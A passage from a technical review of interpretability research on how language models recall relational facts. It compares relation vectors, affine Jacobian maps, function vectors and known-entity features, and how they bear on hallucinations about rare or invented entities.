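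The idea suits uppercasing better than capitals, since "brown" has no stored fact to add before the model copies it. Poland, by contrast, is a familiar country with a one-token name, so enrichment should be easy. The capitals vector also often failed on countries whose capitals the model had hardly learned, as Merullo and colleagues suspect, even though these countries are the most likely to reach the final token without their capital.

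The timing also makes it unlikely that attention copies the country to the final token too soon, before the early feedforward layers can add its capital. In Agarwal's models, the entity takes control of the final token about 60 to 90% of the way through the network, long after those layers have processed "Poland". If the country arrives without its capital, then probably either those layers didn't add the capital or attention didn't copy it. In GPT-2 small, the head that brings in the country also brings in some capitals, so the final token may receive both, in which case the two routes work together.

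Geva and colleagues have run half of a suitable test. They gave the attention layers less enriched subject vectors, taken from earlier in the network, and attention then extracted the answer up to 50% less often. If Merullo and colleagues are right, late feedforward layers should partly make up for this loss, and "Poland" should appear before "Warsaw" more often. Giving attention a vector in which the capital is already easy to read should have the opposite effect. Both versions of the test would need to use capital cities and record the outputs of both the feedforward and attention layers.

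### Whether late layers add something specific to Poland

Most of the conflict disappears when the claims are separated by token position. The remaining disagreement is only about whether the part of the late layers' output that is specific to Poland helps produce the answer "Warsaw".

The fit by Lv and colleagues suggests that this part needn't contribute much. The fit uses the same constant and weights for every country, so it can't store a separate capital for each one. When they replaced the real outputs with the fitted ones, the model's predictions changed little (a KL divergence of 0.21, where 0 means identical predictions). This is persuasive evidence for 15 well-known countries in a small model, but it is weaker than it looks. GPT-2 small often prefers words such as "not" in these prompts, and part of the agreement may concern those words.

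But Geva and colleagues have evidence that feedforward outputs at the final token can depend on the subject. In GPT-2 XL, at least one of these outputs, taken alone, ranked the model's answer first in 31.3% of queries, compared with 68.2% for attention. A vector that was the same for every subject could match only the answers that are common for a relation. The difference from the Pythia results may partly reflect the method, because Chughtai and colleagues summed all the layers, which could hide a single layer that favours the right answer.

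But a layer can favour Warsaw without storing an entry for Poland if attention has already brought a weak "Warsaw" to the final token. A layer that doubles whichever capital it receives will write "Warsaw" for Poland and "Beijing" for China without storing either. The clearest sign of late lookup would be a capital that is absent from a layer's input and present in its output. Geva and colleagues report that in 17.4% of examples, the answer ranked first in attention's output before it ranked first in a feedforward layer's, which fits amplification. In another 10.2%, it never ranked first in attention's output. These examples are the best candidates for late lookup, although the answer could still have been second or third there.

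## Whether one relation vector works for every subject

The late layers may add something that is the same for every country, besides whatever they add for Poland in particular. Merullo and colleagues' patched vector is a candidate, but it put the right capital first in only 21.3% of cases. Other researchers have gone further, replacing most of the computation between subject and answer with one fixed vector or matrix and counting for how many subjects the model still gives the right answer.

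Discussions of these results often merge three claims: that a single vector turns every subject of a relation into its object, that a single matrix together with a constant does so, and that the model itself computes its answers in one of these ways. Researchers can test the first two by deriving the vector or matrix from some subjects and trying it on others. But even if it works, the model may compute its answers differently, just as a straight line can match a curve over a short stretch.

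### What a fixed offset cannot do

Merullo and colleagues pointed out that an exact offset works only for one-to-one relations. If Tim Duncan and Michael Jordan have the same answer, so that s_Duncan + o = s_Jordan + o, then they must also have the same subject vector.

A language model doesn't need an exact match, though, because it outputs whichever word scores highest. Suppose Duncan is at (1,0) and Jordan at (2,0), with "basketball" at (1.5,3). The baseball players George Brett and Babe Ruth are at (6,0) and (7,0), with "baseball" at (6.5,3). Adding the offset (0,3) moves each player closer to the right sport than to the other one. So a single offset can work when several subjects share an answer, as long as the subjects' vectors are already grouped by answer.

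Picking the nearest word doesn't help with antonyms. If "hot" + o = "cold" and "cold" + o = "hot", adding the two equations gives 2o = 0, so the offset does nothing. Write e for the step from "hot" to "cold". For "hot" + o to lie closer to "cold" than to "hot", we need

2(o·e) > e·e

and for the way back we need −2(o·e) > e·e. Both can't be true, because e·e is positive. The same argument covers longer cycles, such as the days of the week. The seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so the left-hand sides add up to zero while the right-hand sides are all positive. At least one day must fail.

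However, an offset only has to fail for one day. If the days lie in a row from Monday to Sunday, an offset of one place gives the right next day for the first six but gives Sunday itself as the day after Sunday. A high average score on such a task is therefore compatible with an offset, and the informative cases are those where the cycle closes, such as Sunday to Monday. The argument also assumes that a word has the same vector as a subject and as an answer, which may not be true when the subject's vector comes from a middle layer and the answer's from the last one.

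Multiplying by a matrix avoids these problems. A matrix can discard whatever distinguishes Duncan from Jordan, swap "hot" and "cold" by a reflection, and map each day of the week to the next by rotating a seventh of a turn.

### One vector that produces antonyms

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues tested fixed vectors on such cycles at the wraparound steps, where an offset along a row would fail. Given "Sunday" in a question-and-answer format without examples, GPT-J repeated "Sunday". When they added their vector for "next item", it answered "Monday", and it also gave "January" after "December" and "a" after "z". With the vector for "previous item", it answered "Sunday" when given "Monday".

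In GPT-J, the antonym vector worked for 48.2% of words and the capitals vector for 83.2% of countries, counting only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. One vector can therefore transfer across subjects even for a relation that no ordinary offset could represent, so the later layers must complete the mapping.

Results from different layers support this. The vectors worked best in the early and middle layers, and their effect fell almost to zero about two-thirds of the way through the network. A vector that supplied the whole step from question to answer should work just as well from a late layer, because the residual stream would carry it to the output. Merullo and colleagues' vector, by contrast, has most of its effect in the last layers. The two results therefore concern different kinds of shared vector, although both include "capital of" as an example.

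Todd and colleagues also checked whether their vectors simply promote certain words. Decoded directly, the capitals vector gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They built substitute vectors that decode to the same 100 top words. The substitute for antonyms worked only 4.8% of the time, but the one for capitals still reached 58.1%, so promoting city names may explain much of the success on capitals. (A substitute that matched the whole vocabulary did worse on capitals, at 29.0%, which is hard to explain on this account.)

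When the capitals vector was added with South Africa as the subject, the five tokens whose log probability rose most were the beginnings of Pretoria, Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. London and Moscow rose much less. An offset alone cannot favour different cities for different countries, so the model must have combined the vector with its information about South Africa. The effect looks more like promoting South African cities in general than promoting the capital, although Pretoria rose most.

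Vectors for different tasks can sometimes be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues made a vector for "the capital of the last country in the list" by taking the vector for the capital of the first country, adding the vector for copying the last item, and subtracting the vector for copying the first. With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the task. The same method gave correct answers 6% of the time for translation into French and 7% for antonyms.

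Results also vary between models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors reached 100% accuracy on capitals and 96% on antonyms in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, but 48% on capitals and 88% on antonyms in a base version of Mistral. If the vectors were offsets, antonyms should be harder than capitals in both models.

### One vector against one matrix

Hernandez and colleagues compared a fixed offset with a full affine map, mainly in GPT-J. They did not train their map on pairs of subjects and objects. Let F be the computation that turns a subject's vector s, at a middle layer, into the last layer's vector at the final token. They calculated the Jacobian of F, a table of sensitivities that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Near a known subject s₀, this gives a straight-line approximation:

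F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W·(s − s₀) = W·s + b

where W is the Jacobian and b = F(s₀) − W·s₀. They averaged W and b over eight examples, with the other seven as worked examples in each prompt, and tried the result on new subjects.

The approximation had the right direction but was too flat. When Hernandez and colleagues moved from one country's vector to another's, the output changed about four times as much as W predicted. They suspect layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the model, and compensated by multiplying W by a constant β:

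o ≈ β·W·s + b

In GPT-J, setting β to 2.25 for all relations raised average faithfulness over the 47 relations from 43% to 59%. With β at zero, the map ignores the subject and gives the same answer for every subject in a relation, but it still matched the model's answer 17% of the time.

The fixed offset in this comparison was the average difference between object and subject vectors over the eight examples. It did worse than the affine map on all four kinds of relation: factual, commonsense, linguistic and those reflecting social bias. This is strong evidence against a single vector that maps a middle layer at "Poland" to the last layer at "is". It is much weaker evidence against the vector in GPT-2 Medium, which acts only once "Poland" has reached the final token. The offset from the middle layer also has to convert the subject into the output's format, and it may fail for that reason alone.

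The affine map matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. The scores for GPT-J differ widely:

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 95% |
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 92% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% |
| Antonym of an adjective | 95 | 69% |
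| Country of a landmark | 91 | 36% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% |

The capitals map, averaged over eight countries, worked on most new countries when it started from the subject's vector after layer 3 of GPT-J's 28 layers. This is evidence against the later layers having a separate neuron for each country. If they did, a Jacobian calculated at France would contain nothing about Poland, and the averaged map would fail on a ninth country. If GPT-J looks up capitals, it has probably done much of that work by the end of layer 3. Maps that started from the subject's input embedding did worse, so the early layers contribute something.

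The results for company CEOs are what we would expect from later lookup. GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly, but none of the linear methods matched it on more than 6% of them. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model uses a non-linear method for this relation, perhaps because there are too many possible names to encode linearly in one layer. But their only map trained on pairs was a regression on eight examples, far too few to determine a matrix with millions of entries, so a linear map may still exist.

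Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the matrix and the constant separately, also in GPT-J, using word pairs from a standard set of analogies. For 14 relations between word forms, such as "society" and "societies", the matrix alone matched the model 90% of the time and the full affine map 95%. For the other relations, the figures were 40% and 61%. Purely additive maps could not reproduce the word forms but did well on some factual and semantic relations. In Llama-7B, where they asked for the colour of things in several languages, adding a constant gave 45%, the matrix alone 19% and both together 70%.

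Offsets probably fail on plurals because the answer "societies" has to preserve nearly everything about "society", and only a matrix can convert that content from a middle layer's format to the output's. With colours, a vector that favours a few common answers gets many right. Feucht and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their vector arithmetic on plurals also began with multiplication by a matrix.

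### What the subject's vector already holds

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, where the affine map matched the model on 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of fathers. They attribute the difference mainly to the subjects' vectors rather than to "capital of" being a more linear relation than "father of". In their account, a country's vector makes its capital easy to read, while a person's vector seldom does the same for the father's name.

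To test this, they calculated a score that never uses the relation's prompt. They put each subject into a neutral prompt, such as "Poland is known for", and took Jacobians J_i from the same prompt with other countries. They then computed

average of J_i·(s_Poland − s_i)

and decoded the result into words. The score for a relation depends on how high the model's own answers rank in these lists. Across 28 relations, the score and the faithfulness of the affine maps had a rank correlation of 0.74. If faithfulness were a matter of the relation alone, a readout made without any request for a capital should not predict how well the capitals map works.

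On this view, a map transfers to a new country when that country's vector already holds the capital in the same form as other countries' vectors. The selector hypothesis requires this condition, which is consistent with Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that probes could read answers in several pretrained models.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as its authors acknowledge. Both measures also rely on linear approximations of the same model, so they could fail together for reasons unrelated to what the vectors contain. In six other models the correlation was weaker, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it varied from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt, and the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the new score did.

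### Few possible answers and empty first tokens

The prediction was least accurate for relations with very few or very many possible answers. A map for the gender associated with a first name has only two possible answers, and a map for a landmark's continent has five, so these maps can often match the model even if the answer is hard to read from the subject's vector. Almost every person in the data has a different father, and maps for that relation nearly always fail, whatever the vectors contain.

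Researchers usually count an answer as correct if its first token is right, which can also inflate the scores. When asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always gives "University" would match the model in all those cases, even if it held no information about the people. For presidents' birth years, faithfulness was at first 100%, because the tokenizer put a separate space before each year and both the map and the model predicted that space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74%.

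Capitals mostly avoid these problems, but the 87.5% figure represents 21 of the benchmark's 24 countries, and the count includes the 16 that served as worked examples or went into the estimate. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the scaling factor by the scores on these same countries. The figure therefore shows how well one matrix can fit the capitals. It is weaker evidence of transfer than the 88% in GPT-J, which comes from countries left out of the estimate.

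### The constant that carries the relation

Each affine map is the sum of a subject term, β·W·s, and a constant. In another experiment from the same study, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant from one relation with the subject term from another. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model could correctly name both cities, including Australia, Brazil and Turkey. This provides the contrast between Canberra and Sydney that the patching experiment in GPT-2 Medium lacked. They also used 24 athletes, with sport and playing position as the two relations.

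| Relation the constant comes from | Subjects | Own subject term | Subject term from the paired relation | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant for capitals and the subject term for largest cities, the map still produced 12 capitals. The constant determined which kind of city the map produced, and the subject term supplied the candidate cities for each country. Both were necessary, and the constant without a subject term produced no capitals. With the constant for capitals and a subject term from the neutral prompt, the map still produced seven capitals.

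This suggests a version of the relation vector hypothesis that the simple offset test would miss:

o ≈ M·s + o_r

Here several relations share one matrix M, which converts the model's information about the subject into the format of the output. Only the vector o_r depends on the relation. This formula resembles the sums that Chughtai and colleagues found at the final token in Pythia.

The evidence for it is still narrow. The relations in each pair are very similar, and a subject term from a prompt about currencies recovered only six capitals. Mothers and fathers would be a better test because both answers are people's names, but the original maps for these relations almost never work. Even the unmodified capital map found only 12 of the 22 capitals, although the model itself gives all 22 correctly. Its mistakes included Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco, both cities with strong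 connections to the country. A vector that holds several associated cities would make such mistakes likely.

### How far maps overlap and vary

If different relations can share a matrix, their maps should be partly interchangeable. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The paper compared the maps' output with the correct answer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had compared theirs with the model's own answer.

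Most maps worked best on their own relation, but groups of maps could replace one another. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait each scored around 65% on all three relations, which is not far above guessing because there are only two answers. The maps for several relations whose answer is a country also formed a group. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract general properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather than encoding fine-grained relations. Some overlaps have a simpler cause. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "brightest" begins with the same token as "bright".

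The maps also compress well. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers when stored separately. Christ and colleagues trained a small network of connected tensors (tables with more than two dimensions) to generate all 47 from fewer than a million numbers, and the generated maps scored higher than the Jacobian maps. This is some evidence for shared structure, but most of the benefit was on subjects seen in training. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

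The network generated useful maps for new relations only if those relations were close to ones it had been trained on. Arithmetic was an exception. After the network was trained on relations such as "plus 6", its maps for unseen operations of the same sort were right 96% of the time. Many such relations share the same ordering of numbers, whereas knowing how to read a country's capital helps little with reading its currency.

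*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tests a definition of linearity from *All or None* (2024) across different models and question wordings. Under this definition, a relation is linear if a linear readout of the subject alone gives the same answer probabilities as the model does after processing the question. The paper applies the definition to properties of whole sentences, such as tense, language and truth, so its results are more about the method than about stored facts.

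A readout trained on the model's answers found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed. For tense, it closely matched both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, while the Jacobian map could not approximate either. A failed Jacobian map is therefore weak evidence that a relation is non-linear, and this may also apply to the relation between companies and their CEOs. For the language of a sentence, the trained readout scored 0.98 for Llama, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.62 for Gemma.

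Changing the answers for truth from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" made little difference in Llama but a considerable one in Gemma, especially in the early layers. For capitals in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that four phrasings gave results between 84% and 87%, so the map for a familiar fact, at least, does not depend on one particular phrasing.

Valer and colleagues also found that Gemma gave nearly the same answer probabilities every time it was asked whether a sentence was subjective. Linearity means very little in this case, because a map can reproduce such answers with its constant alone, much as the GPT-J maps matched 17% of answers with β at zero.

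### Whether the model uses the map

Matching the model's answers doesn't show that the model computes them with a matrix. Hernandez and colleagues therefore ran their maps backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output vector o′ for Cat Stevens, who does, and calculated how Davis's vector would have to change:

Δs = W†·(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions, since a full inverse would amplify noise. After Δs was added to the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis", GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across relations, and 99% of the time for capitals. For several relations, they worked about as well as replacing the subject's whole vector.

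The later layers evidently respond to the directions that the matrix W picks out. But W consists of derivatives of the model, and following a function's derivative changes its output even if the function is curved. The edits also show that derivatives taken at a few subjects work for others. This can happen even when the map describes the computation poorly. For company CEOs, the edits succeeded 31% of the time, although the map predicted only 6% of the model's answers.

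Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverted matrix to find one direction for each answer, such as "located in France". In Llama-2-7B, these directions identified the right answer for new subjects 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier. Subtracting the direction for England from London's vector and adding the one for France made "France" the more probable answer, and such edits succeeded 78% of the time. The method needs several subjects with the same answer, so Chanin and colleagues had to leave out capitals. It therefore works for the very relations that an exact offset cannot handle, provided the subjects' vectors share a direction for the answer.

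Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer in only 2% of cases. When they applied the relation's map to the vector at the subject's last mention, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases. The subject's vector still held the fact in a form that one matrix could extract, but the model took its answer from elsewhere in the prompt.

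## What models do with rare, unknown and invented entities

So far, almost every test has used subjects that the model learned about in training. A general rule and a stored entry would both produce "Warsaw" for Poland, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used. An invented country has no capital that the model could have stored. Any city the model names after "The capital of Slovaria is" must be wrong, and the hypotheses predict different kinds of failure.

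Given an invented country such as Slovaria, a relation vector or an affine map should still produce some city, as when the patched GPT-2 Medium answered "Vienna" for Armenia. A lookup table has no entry for Slovaria, so the model would refuse or give a stock answer. But keys match by degree, and if the name's vector resembles Slovakia's, the table may return "Bratislava". An affine map could also return "Bratislava" because of that resemblance, so this answer doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms. Whether the model names any city at all is better evidence, although a late layer that raises the scores of all cities, like those in Pythia, could supply one after a lookup had found nothing.

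### Guesses and refusals

A model trained only to continue text tends to complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a sport, even though no well-known athlete has that name, because such sentences normally end with one. According to the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model's top answer was "golf", with a probability of only 12.1%, whereas "basketball" got 72.8% when the name was Michael Jordan. We would expect this if the relation raises the probability of many sports at once and nothing about the subject singles one out.

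Instruction training teaches models to decline questions they can't answer, which hides the guesses they would otherwise make. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the sentence about Batkin as plain text, it answers "Pickleball". As a chat assistant, it apologises that it can't find a record of him. In a conversation, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Artificially activating the features for known answers makes the model name a seemingly random sport. The model could evidently still produce a guess, so a chat model's refusal is poor evidence that a lookup found nothing.

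The blog post *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model's representation of whether a question has an answer is distinct from its tendency to abstain.

### Invented subjects and linear relations

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models invent more answers for relations that an affine map fits well. They reasoned that such a relation gives the model a plausible answer for any subject, even one that doesn't exist. They expected the model to refuse more easily for other relations, where it has no ready answer.

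The SyntHal benchmark has 200 questions for each of 15 relations, all about made-up subjects with names assembled from lists of name parts. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five of the 3,000 questions as possibly naming something real. Any definite answer counts as a hallucination. Examples include placing the star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius, placing "Tedoso Hall" in the United States, and naming "Golan Vekstein", who doesn't seem to exist either, as the CEO of "Dalete Systems".

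They measured linearity on real subjects. After fitting a map for each relation on three quarters of the known pairs, they used the rest to check how much closer the map brought the subject's vector to the object's:

linearity = average of [cos(W_r·s + b_r, o) − cos(s, o)]

All four instruction-tuned models invented more answers for the more linear relations. The first three columns of figures give the average share of questions the model answered instead of refusing, under different instructions. The last column gives the correlation between that share and linearity under the first instruction.

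| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | "Answer only if you know" | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% | 0.60 |

The rates change so much with the wording of the instruction that they alone are weak evidence about retrieval. They also depend on training, since the base version of Llama refused 34% of the questions and the instruction-tuned version refused 80%. The correlation is more consistent. It remained in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen when the instruction was removed, though Llama invented too few answers for a meaningful correlation. It also appeared in the base version of Llama (0.81) and in Mistral models with 24 and 123 billion parameters (0.90 and 0.58).

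A more serious problem is that relations differ in how many answers they allow. There are only seven continents, so a model can easily guess one, and a linear map can easily land near one. Lu and colleagues controlled for this in several ways, and linearity usually remained a significant predictor. It was not significant (p = 0.09) when they controlled for the effective number of answers, a count that gives little weight to rare answers. That number and the differences between models explained 61% of the variation in invented answers, and adding linearity raised this to 65%. With only 15 relations, the two explanations are hard to separate.

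Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same correlations (0.57 to 0.81) when they replaced each map with a single average offset from subject to object, so the result doesn't depend on a matrix. A relation vector that moves any subject close to the set of possible answers would explain the pattern as well as an affine map does, even if it couldn't pick the right answer. For example, a map scores well on this measure if it moves every star towards the constellations. Across 28 relations, however, the score did closely track faithfulness (r = 0.86 to 0.90).

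The fitted map still needs to be tested on the invented subjects themselves, for example by applying it to the vector for Bolo-03459 and checking whether it also gives Scorpius. Lu and colleagues compared only the totals for each relation, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The benchmark also leaves out capitals, because the original data contain too few countries, so nobody has yet counted the answers for a few hundred invented countries like Slovaria.

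The same pattern appeared with real subjects. Of 13,960 wrong answers, 81% were of the right type, such as "Nike" for the maker of a "flash shoe", which is really a camera part. This share was higher for more linear relations (r = 0.75 to 0.82). A shared step from subject to answer should produce such mistakes, but the definition of "right type" favours this result because it excludes people who don't exist. For example, "Salomon Menuhin" doesn't count as a plausible father for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, even though it is clearly a father's name. Wrong answers about fathers can easily name people who don't exist, while wrong countries are nearly always real, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between relations whose answers are personal names and relations with a short list of possible answers.

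### Rare entities

Real but obscure entities are a milder version of the same test. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy on a question rises strongly with the number of training documents that mention the entity. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models recall facts reliably only for popular entities.

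For a newer measurement, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For the 16 models whose sizes were comparable, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

where σ is now the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation. Near the middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic add about 0.08 to the quality score, and ten times as many parameters add about 0.22 in the Llama family.

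Effects like these show that a model doesn't find capitals with a rule that needs nothing stored about the entity. With such a rule, it would do as well on Kiribati as on France. The English past tense comes close to being a rule of this kind, since anyone can turn the invented verb "blick" into "blicked". But a country's name seldom determines its capital, so no such rule could exist for capitals.

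A correct rule can give a wrong answer when the entity is poorly stored. In the orderly arrangement of countries and capitals, Poland was at (2,0), and the offset (0,3) took it to Warsaw at (2,3). Suppose Poland were rare in the training text and training had moved it only as far as (3.2,0). The same offset would lead to (3.2,3), and the nearest capital would be Beijing at (4,3). Poor recall of rare entities is therefore compatible with a relation vector, an affine map and a selector, as well as with a missing entry in a table.

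Smith and colleagues explain their curve in similar terms. They propose that each concept has its own vector, which grows stronger the more often the concept appears in the training text, and that overlaps with other vectors act as noise. In this account, the model recalls a concept when its signal exceeds the noise, and a larger model has less noise. The noise would limit both a table and a selector, and they don't claim that their data rule out other explanations. Below a certain size, models filled in a template with made-up references, as we would expect when a model has learned the relation but not the entity.

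Popularity affects some models more than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three popularity groups by the number of Wikidata statements about them. GPT-5.4's recall was 0.47 for the most popular group and 0.34 for the other two, while Llama 4 Scout's was about 0.09 for all three. GPT-5.4's precision was slightly higher for the least popular group than for the most popular (0.69 against 0.62), possibly because it makes fewer statements about the least popular entities.

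### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A model that gives a wrong answer about a rare entity may still have the fact stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from stored facts that the model fails to recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, including two that gave the object and asked for the subject.

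GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning steps they could not recall 25 to 33%. Encoding rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

This weakens the simplest version of lookup, in which a rare entity has no entry. It fits a table whose keys match the original wording better than they match a bare question, or a stored entity whose vector needs more context before a selector can read it. The original passage might also help a model guess, because a hundred words of context can narrow the options even though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the text. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers tend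 to include in the training data, so more obscure facts may be missing altogether.

*ShadowBench* (2026) compares questions that name an entity with questions that leave the model to identify it by association. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had their largest drops, of 20.6% and 16.7%, on little-known figures and works in entertainment, although they recalled such entities well when given the name. The name seems to be important for retrieving the facts. But without it, the model must first identify the entity and may fail at that step, so the drop doesn't show how the model stores the facts.

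### Frequency and linear maps

Merullo, the lead author of the patching experiment in GPT-2 Medium, later studied with Smith and other colleagues whether frequency also affects how models represent facts (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025). They counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 relations occur together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. They then fitted an affine map for each relation and used it to edit subject vectors, as Hernandez and colleagues had done to change a model's output for Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar. The success rate of these edits was their main measure of linearity.

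In the OLMo models, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In OLMo versions saved after 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens, relations that had passed the threshold were already very likely to have good maps. This makes it less likely that the maps simply reflect a more capable model.

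A shared map therefore seems to need many examples, at least in these models. But the counts are averaged over each relation, so they are evidence that "capital of" has a better map than rarer relations, not that this map works better for France than for Kiribati. Relations between countries and their attributes are among the most frequent, but they may be linear for other reasons, such as having few possible answers.

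Star constellations are an exception. Each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average, and edits with the affine map succeeded 44% of the time. Yet OLMo-7B, given five worked examples, named the right constellation for 84% of the stars. It must recall these facts in some way that a single linear map doesn't capture. Per-entity lookup is an obvious candidate, though Merullo and colleagues leave the question open. Some of the answers might also come from the names, since designations such as "Alpha Centauri" contain most of the constellation's name.

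SyntHal classes the same relation as highly linear, with a score of 0.92. Both results can be right, because the studies used different models and measured different things. An edit succeeds only if it makes the model switch from one constellation to another, but a linear map can bring stars closer to constellations in general without choosing well between them. If so, this would explain why models readily place an invented star in Scorpius but need something else to place a real one correctly.

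For dishes and their countries of origin, the order seems to have been reversed, with the shared format coming before much of the knowledge. Edits succeeded 65% of the time when the model's accuracy was still only 42%, and the gap closed later in training.

### How a model recognises a name

A model can refuse selectively only if it can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The feedforward layers in Pythia produce larger outputs for known athletes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found more specific signals in Gemma 2, with similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

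One direction was active almost only for known entities at the last token of the name, and another was active almost only for unknown ones. The same two directions worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-entity direction, while "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-entity direction. The signal is general, but the model must have stored something about the actual titles, because no rule about words would make "Yellow Submarine" more familiar than "Turquoise Submarine".

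Ferrando and colleagues then added these directions to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. With the "unknown" direction, the model refused nearly every question about entities of all four types. With the "known" direction, it refused slightly less often than normal and made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. They had found both directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, so instruction training apparently used a signal already present in that model.

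The directions also affect the readout. The attention heads that copy attributes from the subject to the final token attend less to unknown entities, and adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less to known ones too. This fits the third hypothesis well, since a selector has nothing to read from an entity without stored attributes. A relation vector wouldn't require a check for whether the entity is known, though it doesn't rule one out. However, the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors, so the experiment may exaggerate the signal's normal effect.

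A model can recognise a name but lack the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Features for familiar entities were active and suppressed the refusal, and the model gave a plausible answer from the right field.

The blog post *Localising recognition* traces part of the mechanism in GPT-2 small to one neuron in the first feedforward layer and one attention head. The neuron responds to familiar pairs of words such as "George Bush" and "real estate", but not to unfamiliar ones such as "Bottle Loop". The head raises the neuron's input on a familiar pair by attending almost entirely to the previous token, and lowers it on an unfamiliar pair by spreading its attention over about five tokens.

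Attention heads are relevant to the AND problem for two-token names because they compare the two tokens directly, with a score that depends on the product of the tokens' vectors rather than their sum. The model may therefore store some information about names in the attention weights, and the feedforward layers may receive a name that the model has already partly recognised.

The matching is imprecise because the head's weights are too limited to distinguish all pairs of words. The post's method, which lists familiar pairs from the weights alone, found "Tom Brady" and "Chicago Tribune", but also "Pope Anna", "Snake Village" and "electrical flowers". An invented name made of ordinary parts can therefore be mistaken for a known one. This may explain some of the confident answers in SyntHal, whose subjects have such names, but nobody has tested the connection.

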